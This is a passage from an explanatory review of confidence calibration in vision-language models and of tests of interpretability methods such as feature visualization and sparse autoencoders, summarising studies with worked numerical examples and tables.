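CLIP's calibration also varies with the subject of the images. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the calibration error of CLIP without further training averaged 0.044 across ten image datasets and ranged from 0.016 on general objects to 0.091 on satellite images.

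A model with a low average error can still make many confident mistakes. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, point out that CLIP and similar models can give a high score to the wrong label, such as "husky" for a picture of an Alaskan dog.

Other vision-language models write answers to questions about pictures. They have two kinds of confidence. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. Internal confidence comes from the probabilities the model gave each word as it wrote the answer.

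Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two in Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The test used 100 food photographs with four possible answers each, both undamaged and with 18 kinds and degrees of damage. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

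| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very low resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate darkness | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe darkness | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did, except in severe darkness. In that condition, the model did no better than guessing, but its average internal confidence fell by only 0.057.

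This is a small study by one author. Each of the first three rows rests on 8 to 13 wrong answers, and the wording of the prompt may partly explain why the stated confidence was nearly constant. A second small model, SmolVLM, rarely gave a number, and its internal confidence was a weaker guide. Like the first model, it failed to register severe darkness.

Food photographs also show why calibration and AUROC measure different things. On undamaged pictures, Qwen2-VL-2B was right 99% of the time and its stated confidence was about 0.90, so its calibration error was only 0.09. But its confidence hardly changed from picture to picture, so it couldn't help a user tell the mistakes from the correct answers, which is what AUROC measures.

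Stated confidence was also unreliable in larger models. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, tested Qwen3-VL-4B on 13 sets of questions about pictures, many of them mathematical. Its stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.421 and an AUROC of 0.524. They then trained it to give separate confidences for what it saw and how it reasoned, and combined these with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. For example, 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning combine to 0.45.

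After training, the average calibration error was 0.098 and the AUROC was 0.763. Training can therefore make these models' stated confidence more useful. But the gains were uneven. On MMMU-Pro, a hard test that covers many academic subjects, the calibration error was still 0.335.

### Right answers and acceptable reasons

A model can answer correctly even when its confidence is uninformative or its reason is unacceptable. Qwen2-VL-2B named nearly all the undamaged food photographs correctly, but its stated confidence did not help identify its errors. The X-ray classifiers were mostly right on data from their original sources, and their confidence could have been well calibrated there too. But they used the style of a letter in the corner of the image, which no doctor would accept as a reason to diagnose COVID-19.

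People may also disagree with a network's reasons when it performs as well as they do. Murlidaran and Eckstein (*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, 2026) asked people and nine models from 2017 to 2025 to describe 200 scenes. The five most recent kinds of model, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, were about as accurate as the best human descriptions and almost never missed or invented objects.

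The researchers then covered a third of each picture at a time and measured how much each description changed. Even the recent models sometimes relied on different parts of the picture than people did. The test is coarse, with only three covered versions per picture, and a model that relies on a different part isn't necessarily using a shortcut. It might identify a wedding from the cake while people look at the couple. Still, the result shows that an accurate description doesn't guarantee that a model used the same evidence as people.

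### What an operator can do

Temperature scaling takes little computation, but it can improve only the network's confidence, not its answers or the reasons for them. It also uses the same constant for every picture, so it can't lower confidence only on the unfamiliar ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on satellite images with added cloud, after choosing the temperature on clear images. The table compares calibration errors from three studies.

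| Study | Model and pictures | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Hekler and colleagues | Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Satellite models, severe cloud | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ferdous | Qwen2-VL-2B, undamaged food photographs | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| Ferdous | Qwen2-VL-2B, severe darkness | 0.650 | 0.756 |

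The last two rows show that the correction can make calibration worse. The model was underconfident on undamaged photographs, so scaling raised a confidence of 0.90 to about 0.99. In severe darkness the model was already far too confident, and scaling raised its confidence there too. Hekler and colleagues found the same problem with EVA: scaling increased its calibration error by 0.034 on the most badly damaged ImageNet pictures.

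Other corrections work better on unfamiliar data. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 networks for eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as new scanners, hospitals and patient populations. For a single network, adding a few unrelated pictures, such as photographs of textures, to the set used for calibration helped most. Averaging several networks also helped, as did starting from a large pretrained model. Improving calibration on unfamiliar data often worsened it on familiar data, so an operator has to decide which matters more.

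An operator can also reject unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person. The simplest method rejects any input the classifier labels with low confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with a second dataset, ImageNet-O, of 2,000 pictures of things outside the classifier's classes. One shows a *Tyrannosaurus*, for which the nearest available label is "triceratops". On a scale where random ranking scores 16.7% and perfect detection scores 100%, ResNet-50's confidence scored 16.2%. That low score was expected, because the researchers had picked pictures that a ResNet-50 classified confidently. But the best of the other networks reached only 24.8%, and three alternative detection methods didn't substantially improve on confidence.

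Lin and colleagues had more success with a different task, detecting wrong labels from CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. They recorded the typical range of image features for each class and reduced the confidence when a picture's features were unusual for its predicted class. Across five datasets, this raised AUROC by 4 to 23% over the next best method. With the threshold set to accept 95% of right answers, it also cut the share of errors that got through by 11 to 31%. The method worked with as few as ten labelled pictures per class, but those pictures should resemble the ones the system will receive. Like OpenMax, which also compares an image with what is normal for its class, it might fail against someone who searches for images that evade it.

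Some unfamiliar inputs are easier to catch before they reach the model. Ferdous recommends checking image quality separately, since neither kind of confidence revealed the failure in severe darkness. A program that measures average brightness could reject severely dark photographs without estimating the model's confidence.

Tests on labelled data from the place of use can reveal problems that none of these methods would fix. Even 100 answers can be enough to expose serious overconfidence. If a classifier gives them all at 90% confidence and only 80 are right, chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 answers, getting 16 right instead of the expected 18 could easily be chance. The test pictures also need to cover the conditions that worry the operator, such as poor light or a second scanner.

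A local test measures accuracy and calibration, but it can miss a shortcut that works at both the old and the new site. The X-ray classifiers could have used patients' positions as such a shortcut. To check, a hospital would also have to edit some of its X-rays, for example by covering the side markers or shifting the image, and see whether the predictions change.

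## Tests of the methods that claim to read a network's features

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a confident error shows only that some pattern was enough to produce the label. Two methods are meant to show a network's features more directly. Feature visualization produces a picture of what activates a neuron or direction, and a sparse autoencoder tries to recover the feature directions themselves. Both often produce results that look convincing, so researchers have started to test them where there is little or nothing to find.

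### How feature visualization works

Feature visualization uses gradient ascent on the pixels, usually starting from faint random noise, to raise the activation of a chosen neuron, direction or class logit. Nguyen and colleagues made some of their fooling images by the same optimization, and by itself it usually produces the same kind of noise. To get a recognizable picture, researchers add a regularizer, a term that penalizes unnatural images. The search then maximizes

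$$a(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation, $R(x)$ measures how unnatural the image is, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. $R$ might add up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large for static and small for smooth shapes. Another common technique shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so that only patterns that still work after a small shift can build up.

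Suppose a patch of static activates a neuron at 50 and has a roughness of 30, while a smooth picture of feathers activates it at 35 and has a roughness of 5. The static scores higher when $\lambda = 0$, 50 to 35, but the feathers score higher when $\lambda = 1$, 30 to 20, because the roughness is subtracted. The network is the same in both cases, so a recognizable picture may be largely due to the regularizer.

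Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as a trade-off between images that activate the feature and images that look natural. They propose explaining a feature with a whole distribution of images instead of a single winner. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a natural image and $s(x)$ is the feature's activation, they draw images from

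$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

For example, suppose 90% of natural images have an activation of 0, 9% have an activation of 1 and 1% have an activation of 5. With $\beta = 1$, the shares become 34%, 9% and 56%. The strongly activating images now dominate, but the more common ones still appear. A list of the most activating photographs instead has a sharp cutoff, and Zhou and colleagues show that a small change in the cutoff can change which images people see.

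In practice, they draw such images by steering a diffusion model with the feature's activation. This defines the trade-off clearly, but the diffusion model may add some of the coherent shape itself, like the generator that produced the realistic bell peppers.

### Visualizations and photographs inside the same network

If a visualization for "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on an unmanipulated GoogLeNet in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They visualized the class units in the last layer because each has a known meaning.

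At every layer, the researchers compared the activations for a class's visualization with those for photographs of the same class. They measured similarity with rank correlation, which compares the order of the units from least to most active, and rescaled it so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a cat visualization was about as similar to a cat photograph as a pizza photograph would be. It rose in the last third, nearer the unit being maximized. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. But earlier work had described the middle layers as responding to object parts, so the visualizations should have resembled photographs in those layers if they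 showed how the network processes photographs.

Because the score covers all the units in a layer, a visualization could activate the few units that matter most for "cat" and still score near 0 if the rest of the image is unusual enough. The test also covers only one network and one visualization method. It is still good evidence that these images don't show how the network normally arrives at a label. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualizations while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images.

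### What the highest activation reveals about the others

Even a perfect visualization shows only the images that activate a unit most and least, so a better search or regularizer wouldn't remove this limit. To understand the unit, a person would want to predict its activation for other images.

Someone who knows only the highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, can always guess the value halfway between them. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that if all we know about $f$ is that it is a neural network, no way of reading the visualizations can guarantee a smaller error. For any prediction rule $D$, there is a network $f'$ with exactly the same visualizations and extreme values for which

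$$\max_x \bigl|f'(x) - D(x)\bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

A related theorem shows that the visualizations can't guarantee a correct answer even about whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both results also apply to networks trained to minimize error on a dataset.

Two units with two pixels each are enough to show the problem:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2.$$

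If pixel values range from 0 to 1, both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualizations are identical. But for an image with the first pixel white and the second black, $f$ gives 0.9 and $g$ gives 0.1.

The theorems concern guarantees, so they describe the worst case. They don't show that visualizations of trained networks usually mislead people, and a typical unit may be easier to predict than the worst one. But nobody can tell from the picture which kind of unit it came from. In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, which gives some idea of the typical case, feature visualizations helped people less than photographs did.

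Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualization useful for exploring a network and suggesting what a unit might detect, but not for confirming that the unit detects it. Leading developers of the method had also advised combining it with examples from a dataset.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Feature visualization needs a neuron or direction to start from, and superposition means that the useful directions may not be neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of one layer, without labels. Its encoder takes the layer's activations $h$ and computes a strength for each of a large number of directions:

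$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

Its decoder multiplies each direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds the results to approximate the original activations:

$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i.$$

Training adjusts $e_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $c$ to minimize

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\,\|d_i\|_2.$$

The left term is the reconstruction error, and the right term is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest strengths.

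Researchers call the learned directions features, but the loss doesn't guarantee that they are the features the network uses. The two-neuron layer, for example, stores fur along (1, 0) and wheels along (−0.5, 0.87). A picture with both at strength 1 produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with separate directions for fur and wheels has a penalty of 2λ for this picture. One with a single direction along (0.5, 0.87) reconstructs the activations just as well with a penalty of λ. If fur and wheels often occur together, training will favour a "dog in a cart" direction even though the layer stores the two separately.

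*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of merging among the known failures of autoencoders. An autoencoder can also split one concept across several directions, or learn a general direction that is inactive whenever a more specific one is active, such as a "bird" direction that doesn't activate for penguins.

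### Claude 3 Sonnet and three claims about a feature

The best-known success of sparse autoencoders came from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on its middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active for each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the directions in the largest autoencoder never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, so roughly 12 million were in use.

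One direction was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this direction's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge. Another direction was active for mistakes in computer code. Increasing its activation made the model report an error in code that had none.

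Results like these can support three different claims about a feature. It can *look coherent*, if the inputs that activate it most have something in common. It can *match a concept*, if it is active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent. It can also *affect the output*, if changing it changes the output in the way the concept would predict. A feature could meet any one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, a feature could track snow perfectly but have no effect on the output because the classifier's later layers ignore it.

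Templeton and colleagues tested whether four features with simple meanings matched their proposed concepts. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 passages that activated each feature fitted its concept. The fit was good for strong activations and worse for weak ones. They found it harder to measure how often a feature stayed inactive when its concept was present, so they tested this less thoroughly.

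Changing the activations is the right way to test whether a feature affects the output. But the bridge experiment set the feature to ten times its maximum activation, far outside the normal range, so it doesn't show how much the feature contributes to ordinary answers. The researchers also chose the examples, but in a comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features had a higher average score on an automated measure of interpretability.

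### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers don't have a list of a network's true features, so they often judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs the network's activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this measure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by generating activations from known features. They used 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on these activations.

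When some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while one of the others recovered only 3. So an autoencoder can find the right directions in principle, but good reconstruction doesn't show that it has. Using autoencoder error as a proxy for superposition has the same problem.

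Korznikov and colleagues then compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones on real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. One partly random version kept the decoder's random starting directions throughout training, and another kept a random encoder. A third let each decoder direction change, but kept its cosine with its starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table lists the scores they report for all of these versions.

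| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact in the model without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The editing result is the most worrying because it is the only one of the four that comes from testing the model's output. If a partly random autoencoder does as well as a trained one, success at such edits isn't good evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

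Partly random directions can still reflect a lot of learning, however. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by 37 degrees, and 36% of its squared length can come from training. The encoder in that version also learns when to activate each direction. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are not enough to show that the features are meaningful, which is a weaker claim than that autoencoders learn nothing.

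### Whether vision features look coherent

In vision, people usually judge a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, replaced this with a prediction test. A captioning model described each square of a 4-by-4 grid laid over an image. A language model used the descriptions and activations for five strongly activating images to generate a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then predicted the activations for ten more images, five strongly activating and five random, using only that hypothesis and the new images' descriptions. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

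The researchers tested all 27 combinations of three autoencoder designs, three image networks and three datasets. The autoencoders explained 89 to 99% of the variance, but their average prediction scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43.

Not all of these low scores are evidence of bad features. The captions leave out visual detail, so a feature for a subtle texture could score badly because no caption mentions the texture. Some of the autoencoders also weren't very sparse. About half of all directions were active for each image patch in the simplest design, compared with only 0.8% in the sparsest, whose average scores were 0.28 to 0.43.

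A small survey suggests that the score is somewhat related to human judgment. Sixteen people did the same task for two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

The monosemanticity score, a different measure of coherence based on how similar a feature's activating images are to one another, ranked the autoencoders differently. The combination with the best monosemanticity score (0.106) had a prediction score of only 0.16, while the one with the best prediction score (0.43) had a monosemanticity score of 0.001. Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between the two measures, so a claim that one autoencoder is "more interpretable" than another may depend on which measure the researchers used.

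### Whether they match a concept

Klotz and colleagues compared features with concepts that people had already labelled. They used one dataset of bird photographs labelled with traits such as belly pattern, and another of everyday scenes with the objects labelled. They trained autoencoders on image representations from CLIP and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

They scored each match with $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ (how often the concept is present when the feature is active) and recall $R$ (how often the feature is active when the concept is present):

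$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly, and a feature is active for 80 photographs, including 60 of those 100. Then $P$ = 0.75, $R$ = 0.6 and $F_1$ = 0.67. Because an autoencoder can split a concept across several features, the researchers also tested groups of up to three features, counting the concept as detected if any feature in the group was active.

A feature matched to the label "striped belly" may actually respond to reeds, because striped birds tend to sit on them. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled property, such as the same bird with a plain belly and a striped one. They then measured how often the matched features switched on or off as expected, minus how often they did the opposite. For example, if changing the belly from plain to striped switches the "striped"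 features on in 45 of 100 pairs and off in 5, those features add 0.40 to the score. If the "plain" features switch off in 35 pairs and on in 5, they add 0.30, for a total of 0.70 out of a possible 2.

This score fell almost to zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations. The $F_1$ scores also fell clearly, but the monosemanticity score hardly changed. So at least some tests of vision features can distinguish a trained autoencoder from a random one, which supports the reply that the problem lies partly with the usual measures. But an untrained autoencoder is an easier baseline to beat than the partly random ones used by Korznikov and colleagues, because much of the network in those was still trained.

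Larger autoencoders weren't always better. For one design tested on birds, the $F_1$ score rose as the number of directions increased to 2,048, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. More directions offer more chances to find one that happens to correlate with a label. All the autoencoders scored well below classifiers trained directly on the labels, so the representations contained information about these concepts that the individual features didn't capture.

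The tests with edited pairs change the picture and measure the feature's response, so they support a claim about what the feature detects. They don't test how the feature affects the network's output. They also depend on the labels, so they can't recognize a feature that detects something nobody labelled.

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to study features without such labels. Two features can activate for the same patch of the same birds, one because of a pattern and the other because of how dense the pattern is, so we can't distinguish them by looking at the photographs that activate them most. The researchers therefore strengthen or weaken one feature in the network's representation and use a decoder to turn the result back into an image. The change in the image suggests what the feature encodes.

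They tested whether this helps a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, predict which of two new photographs activates a feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy in per cent for 1,000 features from DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, on each of two datasets.

| Evidence about the feature | North American birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 74.1 |
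| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| The same, with edited images | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| The same, with edited images | 74.8 | 76.2 |

The edited images made predictions a little better on birds but slightly worse on ImageNet. Adding photographs that weakly activate the feature helped more on both, and it is much simpler. The edited images also depend on a trained decoder, so some of the visible change may come from the decoder.

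### Whether changing them changes the output

If a feature belongs to the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same layer should find it too. But autoencoders that start from different random weights ("seeds") often learn different features, and two features that point the same way can still be active for different parts of an image. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compares the effects of removing each of the two features.

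The experiment paired every feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another, so that the directions agreed as closely as possible overall. For a sample of pairs, Li subtracted one feature from the layer, ran the rest of the network and recorded the change in its output, $\delta$. Removing the partner instead gave a change $\delta'$. A pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

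with both sums over the same set of test images. Two changes of equal size pass if the angle between them is less than about 29 degrees.

Each setting had five autoencoders and 2,560 sampled pairs.

| Network and layer | Directions | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
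| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

When Li paired trained features with those of autoencoders whose directions stayed random, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. This control is easy to beat, because a paired feature must point in almost the same direction to pass, and the closest of 6,144 random directions in a 768-dimensional layer typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given feature.

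The agreement between trained autoencoders is more informative. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that autoencoders may reduce their loss while their directions stay close to the random starting ones. If so, autoencoders with different starting directions would rarely agree. The features that passed in Li's experiment must therefore have got their directions from the activations, at least in these vision networks, but the many that failed might not have.

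Splitting doesn't seem to explain the failures. In the setting with the most passes, a fitted combination of all the second autoencoder's features reproduced 1,852 of the removals, compared with 1,790 for the single partners. The autoencoder's size may matter more. In an earlier trial on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 directions instead of 3,072, only 41% of pairs passed. Klotz and colleagues similarly found that a larger set of directions can be less reliable, though Li had used the trial to develop the test.

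The test shows that removing a feature has a repeatable effect on the network's output, but not that the effect matches the feature's name. Li wanted to check whether partner features also shared a name, but the available labels covered too few features. The network's output was a set of vectors rather than a class label, so the test also doesn't show whether removing a feature would change a classifier's label.

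### Using recovered features to explain confident errors

None of these evaluations tests whether recovered features can explain or predict a classifier's confident mistakes. Gu and colleagues cite related studies in which editing sparse features reduced the number of objects that models falsely reported, or improved image classification without further training. Such edits can be useful even if nobody knows why a particular image was misclassified. Gorton and Lewis counted how many autoencoder directions were active in attacked images, but a count doesn't identify the feature that caused an error.

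A direct test could start with photographs like the snowy bench labelled "husky". If a "snow" feature is responsible, removing it should shrink the gap between the "husky" logit and the others much more than removing other equally strong features does. Researchers should also be able to use the feature to predict which new photographs the classifier will mislabel.

Fooling images would be harder to explain, because an autoencoder trained on photographs may reconstruct a layer's activations for static badly and could leave out the part that produces the label. Researchers could check this by replacing the activations with the reconstruction and running the rest of the classifier. If the confident label disappears, the autoencoder's features don't explain it, even if they look coherent.
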